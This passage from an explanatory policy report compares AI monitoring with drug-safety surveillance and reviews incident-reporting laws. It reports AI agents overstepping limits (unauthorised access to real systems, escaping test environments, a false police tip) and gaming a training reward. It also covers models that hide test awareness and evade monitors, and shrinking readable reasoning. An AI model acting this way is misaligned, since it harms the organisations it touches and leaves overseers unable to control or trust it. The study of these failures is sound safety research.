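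3. Can use be stopped, and does stopping help? An operator can suspend a whole fleet or one type of road at once, and it can send every car the same update. A doctor can only stop clozapine one patient at a time. But the construction-zone fault survived the first attempt to fix it, and the same update can also give every car a new fault. Stopping an individual car is not always safe, either. The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian while trying to pull over.

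4. Are all users counted, and are their outcomes known? The operator logs every mile and has a sensor record of nearly every crash. The US clozapine registry, which missed about a third of patients and almost all outcomes in its last years, had nothing like this. The weakness is that the operator controls the data. It can withhold the mileage, and after a crash it writes the account on which the regulator first relies. To find out how badly someone was hurt, Waymo itself requests the police report.

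5. What benefit does the monitoring cost? Reporting costs staff time and some commercial secrecy, but no passenger loses a ride because a form is late. Restrictions that follow from the reports can cost more. If people drove themselves instead, each million miles on city streets would bring about 3.1 more injury crashes by Waymo's figures, or 1.2 by those of Teoh and colleagues. Nobody has published a comparable figure for freeways, so it is unclear whether California's ban prevents more injuries than it causes.

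## General-purpose models and catastrophic failures

Researchers can compare Waymo with human drivers because both have had enough crashes to count. They cannot make such a comparison for the failures that people fear most from general-purpose models, because disasters on that scale are so rare or so new that nobody can give a rate for them. A model could help someone kill large numbers of people, for example with a biological weapon. It could also make a major cyberattack possible, or take harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assesses some of these dangers in its *Risk Report* (2026), using phrases such as "very unlikely" where a drug label would give a percentage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that the technology is changing too fast for a stable scientific consensus.

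### Incidents without a rate

Models have already done harm on a smaller scale. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes several incidents involving agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to OpenAI's own computers and to those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department.

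Even for incidents like these, the rate depends almost entirely on the denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Claude Mythos 5, an advanced model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left the model's internet access on, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

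Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, mostly from training and testing, for *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It found four other incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems, or fewer than one per 100 million transcripts. Neither this figure nor AISI's measures the risk from a released model, because AISI was testing without the usual safeguards and in most of Anthropic's transcripts the model probably had no way to reach a real system.

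### What developers watch

Developers screen requests and replies automatically. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that check the inputs and outputs of the company's released models and block prohibited activity such as writing malware. In a post reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has also seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. This screening raises false alarms for the same reason that screening for suicidal users does. It is also harder, because a vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask the same question.

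Account checks can make screening more effective. Suppose software catches 95% of dangerous requests, each independently of the others. Someone who can always open a new account has a 64% chance of getting at least one of 20 requests through (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the first alarm permanently ended that person's access, the chance would be 5%. This works only if the developer knows who its customers are. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that proposals for identity checks were designed for large customers who rent computing power to train models. A deployed model receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other programs.

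Developers also keep records of what agents do, and often use one model to review another's actions. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI case in which the monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent was not stopped for another two and a half hours. After its own incidents, Anthropic built something close to a gate for its test environments, a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Until then, Anthropic had mostly reviewed a sample of test transcripts after the event.

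Old records can reveal incidents that nobody noticed at the time, if the search covers the right records. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The company had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and in August it discovered a fourth incident in one of these, from January 2026. It then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found all four known incidents and no others as severe.

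A search that detects only 47% of incidents still has about a 5% chance of finding all four (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so finding four out of four is compatible with missing about half of all incidents. The four may also have been easier to find than any that remain.

Aggregate analysis looks at patterns across many users instead of individual conversations. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, a research team's web page, describes large-scale studies of how people use Claude and a dataset for outside researchers. Such studies can supply a denominator for calculating rates or show that a new use is spreading, but they are unlikely to reveal one attacker among millions of users.

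### Estimating failures too rare for a test

By the rule of three, it takes 3 billion tests without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one in a billion requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gets more information from a smaller test by measuring how close each request comes to producing a failure.

A model's replies vary, so the same request may get a safe reply 999 times and a dangerous one the next time. The probability of a dangerous reply is the request's elicitation probability, p. Jones and colleagues found that the highest p in a set of requests rises predictably as the set grows. For the riskiest of n requests, the relationship is approximately

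−ln p = c × n⁻ᵏ

where c and k are constants that researchers estimate from the riskiest requests in their test. Taking logarithms again gives a straight line, which they can extend to larger numbers of requests:

ln(−ln p) = ln c − k × ln n

Suppose that the riskiest of 100 requests produces a dangerous reply once in a million attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the line predicts that it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase:

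| Number of requests | −ln p | Chance that the riskiest one gets a dangerous reply |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | about 1 in 15 |

Testers who tried each of the 1,000 requests once would have had at least a 90% chance of seeing no failure. The forecast shows that the model could still fail in a million requests.

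Jones and colleagues report that their forecasts predicted the emergence of behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking power-seeking actions, for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. This improves on the rule of three, but forecasting behaviour over a billion requests would still require testing at least a million.

The forecast also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests. That is reasonable for ordinary users, but someone trying to misuse the model will search for requests that work. Testers have to define the failure in advance, so the method can't predict one that nobody has thought of. A dangerous reply also usually won't lead to a catastrophe, because most people who receive one will not carry out an attack, and nobody has good data on how many would.

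In related work, researchers try to find realistic examples of rare behaviours, which developers could study before release. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for finding them. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, in which researchers sample many replies, keep the few that show the behaviour and train the model to produce more like them. The baseline needs some real examples to start from, so it is of little use when ordinary sampling never produces the behaviour.

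### What could play the part of the neutrophil count

Researchers can measure elicitation probability before any harm occurs, which is also one of the main advantages of the blood count. But they measure it in tests, and to monitor a model in use, developers need a sign they can check while the model is working.

The most widely used candidate is the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working through a problem before it answers or acts. Rein notes that in the recent incidents models left a great deal of evidence in their reasoning and logs. But the reasoning is becoming less informative, because newer models can do more without writing anything down. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI measured this with mathematics problems. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student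 about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), AISI's technical report, concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

Developers can slow the loss of readable reasoning in their models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that a company might turn down a slightly more capable design if it would make the model's reasoning much harder to read. Any company that does so gives up some performance that its competitors may keep.

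Another possibility is to read the model's internal activity directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that turns it into text:

1. As a model processes text, its internal state at each point is a long list of numbers.
2. A second model, which starts as a copy of the first, writes a description of those numbers in ordinary language.
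3. A third model, also a copy at first, tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone.
4. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original state.

Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. That check matters because training rewards descriptions for enabling reconstruction, not for being true, so a description could help the third model and still mislead a human reader.

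Anthropic now uses tools of this kind in its production monitors. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that a complete account of how models work had proved difficult, while turning their internal activity into text was proving more practical. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Cheating during training may be an earlier sign. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to an imaginary "reviewer" and gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty. It discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. Later it deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks in which cheating was rewarded. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It did not behave as badly before that training, which is good evidence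 that rewarding cheating can cause more serious misbehaviour, though not that all serious misbehaviour starts with cheating. Anthropic also found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

The evidence for each of these signs is far weaker than the evidence for the neutrophil count. Doctors had seen low counts precede fatal infections, and the US registry later recorded hundreds of severe cases. Researchers have no comparable set of AI catastrophes, so they test their tools on models they have deliberately trained to misbehave. A tool that works on these models may miss failures that arise in other ways.

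### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas taking a patient's blood does not change their neutrophil count. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases.

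A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. But when 96% of runs show signs of suspicion, it is hard to find out whether suspicion changes what the model does, because only about four runs in a hundred are left for comparison. Even those four may not be a clean comparison if a model can suspect a test without saying so, as Claude Opus 4.6 did.

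A model that suspects it is being tested is not always more careful, and if it is wrong about the test, it could do more harm in the real world. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the testers' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to real systems. Anthropic's preliminary explanation is that when the models found evidence that the systems were real, they may have interpreted it to fit their belief that they were in a simulation.

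AISI also tested whether models could escape from simulated test environments without setting off a monitor that saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected environment, Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The 45% therefore measures the model's ability to escape undetected more than its tendency to try. AISI had switched off the safeguards for this test. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

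### Other differences from a drug

Clozapine patients benefit from an accurate blood test, but people who plan to misuse a model have strong reasons to evade monitoring. They are therefore likely to be underrepresented in the developer's data, and a fall in alarms could mean that they are making fewer attempts or hiding them better.

Clozapine also stayed the same, so doctors could apply data from the 1990s decades later. Much of what researchers learn about one version of an AI model may not hold for the next. AISI reported its incident with Mythos 5 in August 2026 and published results for Mythos 5.2 in early December. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that fast development and rising computing costs are putting pressure on the people who test models.

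Clozapine's main risks fall on the patient who takes it, so the Dutch guidelines can give that patient a say in long-term testing. The victim of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model involved, so a user's consent can't determine how much monitoring is enough.

The biggest gap is in models whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are public. Anyone can copy the weights and run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see how it is used, and no one can recall the copies. Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use and finds that 15 have a commercial basis today. But none is adequate against a capable state that runs a model itself, and further training can remove controls built into the model. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, though a second person checked seven and agreed exactly on five. If someone planning misuse can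 choose between a monitored model and a downloaded one, monitoring helps only to the extent that the monitored model is more capable or easier to use.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot assessment of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, METR examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Misalignment means a model acts on aims its developer did not intend.

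In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the report's assessment of risk as their best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

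The reviewers can agree with the conclusion and still doubt the method, because a model that is unable to cause a catastrophe is safe whether or not monitoring works. But each more capable version weakens that reassurance and makes the reviewers' doubts matter more.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication or redact the text. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But someone who reads only a company's own report can find gaps in its argument, not incidents the company missed.

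METR had much more access for a second review, published in November, of the risks from AI that automates AI research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Two laboratories given the same blood sample would rarely disagree about whether a count was below 500, but deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold like Anthropic's takes judgement, which outsiders can't check without confidential data.

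### The five questions

1. Is there an early sign? Several candidates exist, but none has been shown to precede most serious failures. For misuse, blocked attempts are the nearest thing to one, and they reveal only the people who get caught.

2. Does it leave time to act? It depends on the failure. Cheating in training can leave weeks before release. An agent that is already attacking a system may need only minutes, so only an automatic block is fast enough. Someone who gets help with a biological weapon would probably still need a long time to build it, but that time is only useful if the developer notices and can tell the authorities who the person is.

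3. Can use be stopped, and does stopping help? A company can switch off a model on its own servers at once, as Anthropic had to do with two models in June 2026 under US export controls. It can't do that with published weights, or take back instructions that a misuser has already copied.

4. Are all users counted, and are their outcomes known? A developer can count accounts and requests on its own servers, but it may not know who is behind them, and it can't count the people who run a downloaded copy. Its records show what an agent did, not necessarily what followed. The owners of the system that Claude entered in January 2026 could not have heard about it from Anthropic until at least August, because the company did not know.

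5. What benefit does the monitoring cost? Users lose privacy, and Ansari notes that the problem is sharper when a company monitors every request than when it monitors training runs. Biologists and security researchers will also have legitimate work blocked. Anthropic reduces the safeguards for some organisations that test its models or do defensive security work, but AISI's test shows that such exceptions carry a risk of their own.

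### Monitoring before an early sign is known

The best argument for starting now is that researchers need records to discover an early sign. Without its saved transcripts, Anthropic could not have found the January incident in August or studied what the model had written before it acted. A company that waits for a validated sign before collecting data may never find one. Lesser incidents can also reveal a fault before it causes a catastrophe, as happened when Waymo's cars drove into construction zones before anyone was hurt.

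Waiting for enough deaths to estimate a rate would also be a poor policy when one failure could kill thousands of people. But the value of monitoring depends on how likely such a failure is, as well as how many people it would kill. Suppose an attack would kill 100,000 people and monitoring would prevent one such attack in ten. If the yearly chance of an attack without monitoring is 1 in 1,000, monitoring would save an average of 10 lives a year. If it is 1 in a million, monitoring would save an average of one life per century. No one has the data to choose between those figures, so economists can't yet do the kind of cost-effectiveness analysis they did for clozapine.

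One argument against early monitoring is that it can reassure people without protecting them. If the reviewers are right to doubt that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, a year without alarms is weak evidence of safety. Regulators could also choose the wrong measure and keep it too long, as the US did with its original clozapine thresholds. A rule that relies on models' written reasoning could become outdated within a few releases.

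Such a rule could even make the sign it relies on useless. If developers had to show regulators reasoning free of suspicious content, they would have an incentive to train models to produce such reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid training on a model's reasoning because it fears this teaches the model to hide what it is doing. It found that it had accidentally trained on reasoning in a fraction of its training runs.

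These objections apply more to gates than to records. A gate built on an unproven sign blocks legitimate users from the first day and may not stop dangerous ones. Keeping records of what agents do burdens users much less, if the company limits who can read them and how long it keeps them. The records must also be reliable. Rein argues that developers should protect the systems that store and display them as critical security infrastructure, because an agent that could alter its own records could hide what it had done.

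## Laws and proposals that require monitoring of deployed AI

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws requiring some monitoring of advanced or high-risk AI, mostly through incident reports. Only the companion-chatbot laws, which require companies to look for suicidal users, come close to checking each user for early signs of harm. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026), no other jurisdiction had an AI-specific reporting duty as of May 2026, although rules for particular products, such as NHTSA's crash-reporting order, cover some AI systems.

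### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets separate duties for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, lending or policing, or as safety components in products such as machinery. A general chatbot usually falls outside this group.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, requires the provider (usually the developer) to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime. This goes further than incident reporting because the provider has to look for problems before anyone complains. The European Commission's *Recital 155* explains that the aim is to let providers correct faults in time, including in systems that keep learning after release. It also excludes sensitive operational data held by law enforcement,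 so monitoring could be weakest where a mistake can lead to a wrongful arrest.

The Act does not specify how providers should analyse these data. The original version, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the European Commission to issue a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced the template with guidance due by 2 September 2027. The Commission had proposed the change to give companies more flexibility.

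The current text of the European Commission's *Article 73* also requires providers to report serious incidents. A provider has at most 15 days after learning of an incident to report it to the authority in the country where it happened. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the cause until it has told the authorities.

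The EU duty to report depends on a causal link between the system and the harm, or the reasonable likelihood of one. If triage software ranks a patient too low and the patient suffers lasting damage, the provider has to judge whether its own product probably contributed. For a death, a suspected link is enough. US drug rules and NHTSA's crash order do not make reporting depend on causation. A provider in the EU that is unsure could decide not to report, although doubtful cases are the ones in which an authority would gain most from comparing reports across companies.

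Most providers do not have to meet these requirements yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same dates for incident reporting, but Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology laws, lists Articles 72 and 73 as applying to AI in some regulated products since August 2026.

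Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. The guidance on monitoring plans is due three months before the first high-risk rules apply, so another delay could leave providers without it when those rules take effect.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees such models. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. Providers that follow it then send updates every four weeks and a final report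 within 60 days of resolving the incident. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies less reluctant to file one.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

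1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
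4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth category could give warning before anyone is hurt, and it is narrow. The January 2026 incident in which Claude entered a real system would probably not count, because it caused no known injury and Claude was not trying to deceive Anthropic.

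New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in 2027 and has a shorter deadline. Mengesha and colleagues note that both state laws cover only a few developers and do not require public disclosure of incidents.

| Duty | Who reports | To whom | Deadline for first report | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | 2 to 15 days | December 2027 or August 2028 |
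| EU, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | AI Office | "Without undue delay" (2 to 15 days under the code) | August 2025 |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Largest frontier developers | New York State | 72 hours | 2027 |

Laws that mainly cover catastrophes will produce very few reports, and an absence of reports is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the chance of a reportable disaster were 26% every year, independent of other years, there would still be about a 5% chance of ten years without one ((1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

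None of the four duties requires companies to report how many people used the system, so none provides a denominator for incident rates. The EU requires a high-risk system to pass a conformity assessment before it goes on sale, but this assessment applies once to the product and does not depend on how each user is doing. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no approval step. SB 53 requires a yearly review of which developers it should cover, but none of the four duties has an expiry date like the one in NHTSA's crash order.

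### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

The US government can remove a model from use without any of these reporting systems. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

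Export controls let the government act on what a model can do without waiting for a record of harm, which is an advantage if the feared harm is a major cyberattack. But Williams and Scurrell (2026) point out in *The Watchtower Imperative* that no independent evaluators could contest the decisions to release, suspend and restore the models. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging whether 19 days was too long or too short.

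The EU's procedure is slower and more open. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office supervises most systems in which one company built both the model and the product. It can inspect premises, demand documents and order a system off the market. To speed up compliance, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. It must send the company its preliminary findings before it finds a breach. It must also publish the final decision, which the company can challenge in the EU's Court of Justice. These steps could delay action in an emergency.

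A withdrawal under either power affects everyone who uses the model, including people at no risk and security researchers who rely on it to find flaws. It is more like the removal of clozapine from most markets in 1975, when patients who were doing well also lost access, than like the blood-test requirement, which stopped the drug for one patient at a time.

### Medical AI

The FDA also regulates medical devices, including software that reads scans or predicts which patients will get worse. Under Section 522 of the US food and drug law, it can order a surveillance study of a moderate- or high-risk device on several grounds, including that a failure would probably have serious health consequences. An order can usually run for up to three years. Because the FDA chooses when to issue an order, it can concentrate on the most dangerous devices, but it has to identify them first.

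Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, want monitoring for every digital health tool that uses AI to make predictions. They cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after release. Manufacturers of the other 91% still have to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but somebody has to notice the device's part in the harm first. For example, a doctor who relies on software that misses a tumour may never learn that the tumour was visible.

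A tool can also get worse without any change to its software. A hospital may start treating older patients or buy a different scanner, or a new treatment may change what a symptom predicts. Dolin and colleagues propose checking for this in two stages. The first stage compares current patient data with data from before the tool's release. If the data differ significantly, the second stage tests whether the tool's accuracy has fallen by more than an agreed amount.

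The second stage needs many patients whose correct diagnosis is known. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

patients from before the change and as many from after it. For a fall from 90% to 85%, that is about 680 in each period. If only one small group is affected, say 5% of patients, the hospital has to wait until about 13,700 patients have passed through to collect 680 from that group. Confirmed diagnoses often arrive months late, and some never arrive.

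Testing many groups also produces false alarms. A hospital that checks 20 groups every month at the 5% significance level would expect 12 false alarms a year even if the tool never changed. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical methods that limit the share of false alarms, but stricter tests generally need even more patients.

The best argument for monitoring every tool is that the FDA cannot predict which hospital will change its scanners or start seeing different patients. But confirming diagnoses is expensive, which is the best reason to monitor only some tools. One compromise would be to compare patient data for every tool, which software can do cheaply, and check results against confirmed diagnoses only for tools whose errors could do serious harm. These high-risk tools would need regular accuracy tests even when their patient data looked stable, because comparing data alone would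 miss a change in what the same symptoms indicate.

### What other proposals take from drug safety

Several AI proposals cite drug or vaccine safety as a model, but none appears to cite clozapine monitoring. Most borrow incident reporting rather than compulsory tests of each user.

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) base their proposal in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* partly on the US vaccine reporting system. Anyone affected by an AI system could report a problem, and an administrator would group similar reports and act on the patterns. Their example is an update to ChatGPT in April 2025. Users complained online that it encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories, and OpenAI reversed it about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that the complaints worked because the fault was widespread and easy to share on social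 media. A fault that affects a small group and attracts less interest online might go unnoticed.

Like the vaccine system, a reporting system for AI should be able to find harms that nobody thought to look for, but it would be less able to show whether the product caused them. Analysts could compare reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination with the usual rate of the disease, but there is no usual rate at which people come to believe in a conspiracy theory after a long conversation. People with delusions are also unlikely to recognise them as a harm. Dai and colleagues would let relatives report too, which would help, since nearly half of the 185 accounts of chatbot harm in the earlier survey came from people other than the user.

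*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by California's governor, recommends requiring developers to report harms and letting users report them voluntarily. Reporting would at first cover a short list of harms, because overly broad criteria in other fields have buried useful reports among trivial ones. The list would grow as evidence comes in.

Two sets of reports could also show how much both of them miss. Suppose developers report 40 incidents, users report 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The developers have then reported 12 of the users' 30 incidents, or 40%. If they report the same share of all incidents, the total is

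40 ÷ 0.4 = 100

The two lists together contain 58 different incidents, so 42 are missing from both. The estimate assumes that users' reports don't make a developer's report more likely. In practice, well-publicised incidents would tend to appear on both lists, so the true total would be higher than the estimate.

Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that a developer could gain an exemption from compulsory reporting by testing enough before release and publishing a summary. Such an exemption would work poorly for rare harms, which even good testing tends to miss.

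One better proposal for the missing denominator is that websites that host models could publish download counts, and companies that run models for others could publish request counts. Developers cannot see how widely people use a model with public weights, but these counts would give some idea. Requests are the better measure because a download could mean one test or a million uses.

Mengesha and colleagues use epidemiology's distinction between exposure and harm. In one case study, they ask how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when US users sought support. A public database built from news reports had two matching entries for 2024, each about one person. For 2025 it had 12, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases in total. Only six of the 12 were about individuals. Most of the apparent increase probably came from three entries that each covered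 many people, including one based on a statement from OpenAI about its users.

To judge whether chatbots became more dangerous, an analyst needs the harm (H) and the exposure (E) in both years. The change in harm per conversation is

(H₂ ÷ E₂) ÷ (H₁ ÷ E₁)

Mengesha and colleagues treat the errors in the four estimates as independent. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of u, the result could be wrong by a factor of u^√4, or u². So if each estimate is known only to within a factor of two, harm per conversation has to rise about fourfold before the analyst can be confident that it rose. If the press misses the same share of cases every year, some of the error cancels and the analyst can detect a smaller rise.

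Williams and Scurrell cite a 55% rise in documented AI incidents, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, as a sign that safety work is falling behind deployment. But if AI use grew by more than 55% and reporting habits stayed the same, the number of incidents per use fell.

Williams and Scurrell propose adapting drug surveillance to AI users at six stages of life, from early childhood to old age. Longer sessions may be harmless for most adults but a sign of dependence in a teenager, and an average over all users would hide the difference. Clozapine's single blood threshold caused a similar problem for people with benign ethnic neutropenia. But a company can only apply different standards if it knows its users' ages, and collecting proof of age reduces their privacy. Measuring six equally large groups separately also requires about six times as many users in total as measuring one group with the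 same precision. Williams and Scurrell acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the traits they would measure, such as a user's ability to stop.

Ansari draws lessons from drug safety, banking and aviation, starting from a gap in the law. Rules such as the EU's classify models as posing a systemic risk based on the computing power used to train them. A developer can stay under the limit and compensate by letting the model do more computing each time someone uses it. Ansari suggests that this might reduce the training needed for a task from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁴. This is like classifying a drug by how it was made, without considering the dose. The gap matters mainly for models below the threshold, because Article 55 covers the use of models above it. For deliberate misuse, banking is probably a better model than medicine, since money launderers also try to avoid detection.

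### Objections and replies

Small firms may struggle with the cost of monitoring. According to the Digital Omnibus, late standards and missing national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. It extends some of the AI Act's relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only provided more time. A delay gives companies longer to prepare but does not reduce the work required.

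Bommasani and colleagues reply that incident reporting is comparatively cheap, because a company incurs costs only when something goes wrong. That is true of filing a report, but not of finding incidents, which Article 72 requires and which took Anthropic a search of 481 million transcripts. Governments also have to read the reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimated cost of billions of dollars over ten years for the US system of compulsory cyber-incident reports, though they expect the benefits to be much larger.

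Exempting companies with few employees would lower the burden, but a small company can have millions of users. The number of users is a more sensible threshold for preventing large-scale harm, and Bommasani and colleagues suggest it for that purpose.

The privacy objection is weaker for incident reports, which cover one event and can leave out names, than for screening software, which has to scan everyone's conversations to find incidents. Bommasani and colleagues say that most of the information they want companies to publish is not personal, but they make an exception for detailed usage data. Ansari adds that the law on monitoring individual requests is less developed than the technology.

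Bommasani and colleagues note from studies of vaccine reactions that under-reporting is a problem even where reports are compulsory. They suggest confidential reporting and some protection from penalties, as in aviation. These incentives may work less well for AI companies. Pilots who report near misses make later flights safer for themselves and everyone else on board, but a company already facing lawsuits over its chatbot may expect a report to help the plaintiffs. Companies also cannot report incidents they have not noticed, whatever legal protection they have.

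Rules can also stay in force after the evidence stops supporting them. The US kept its original clozapine thresholds for 26 years. Bommasani and colleagues recommend frequent reviews and would let regulators replace any measure that stops being useful. The EU's switch from a binding template to guidance should make monitoring plans easier to update, although companies will also find guidance easier to ignore.

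Reviews need data, but governments can relax rules before any exists. The 1998 cut in clozapine testing followed an analysis of almost 97,000 patients. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI before most providers had to file any reports under Article 73, so it based the decision on the difficulty of complying, not on how often the systems caused harm.
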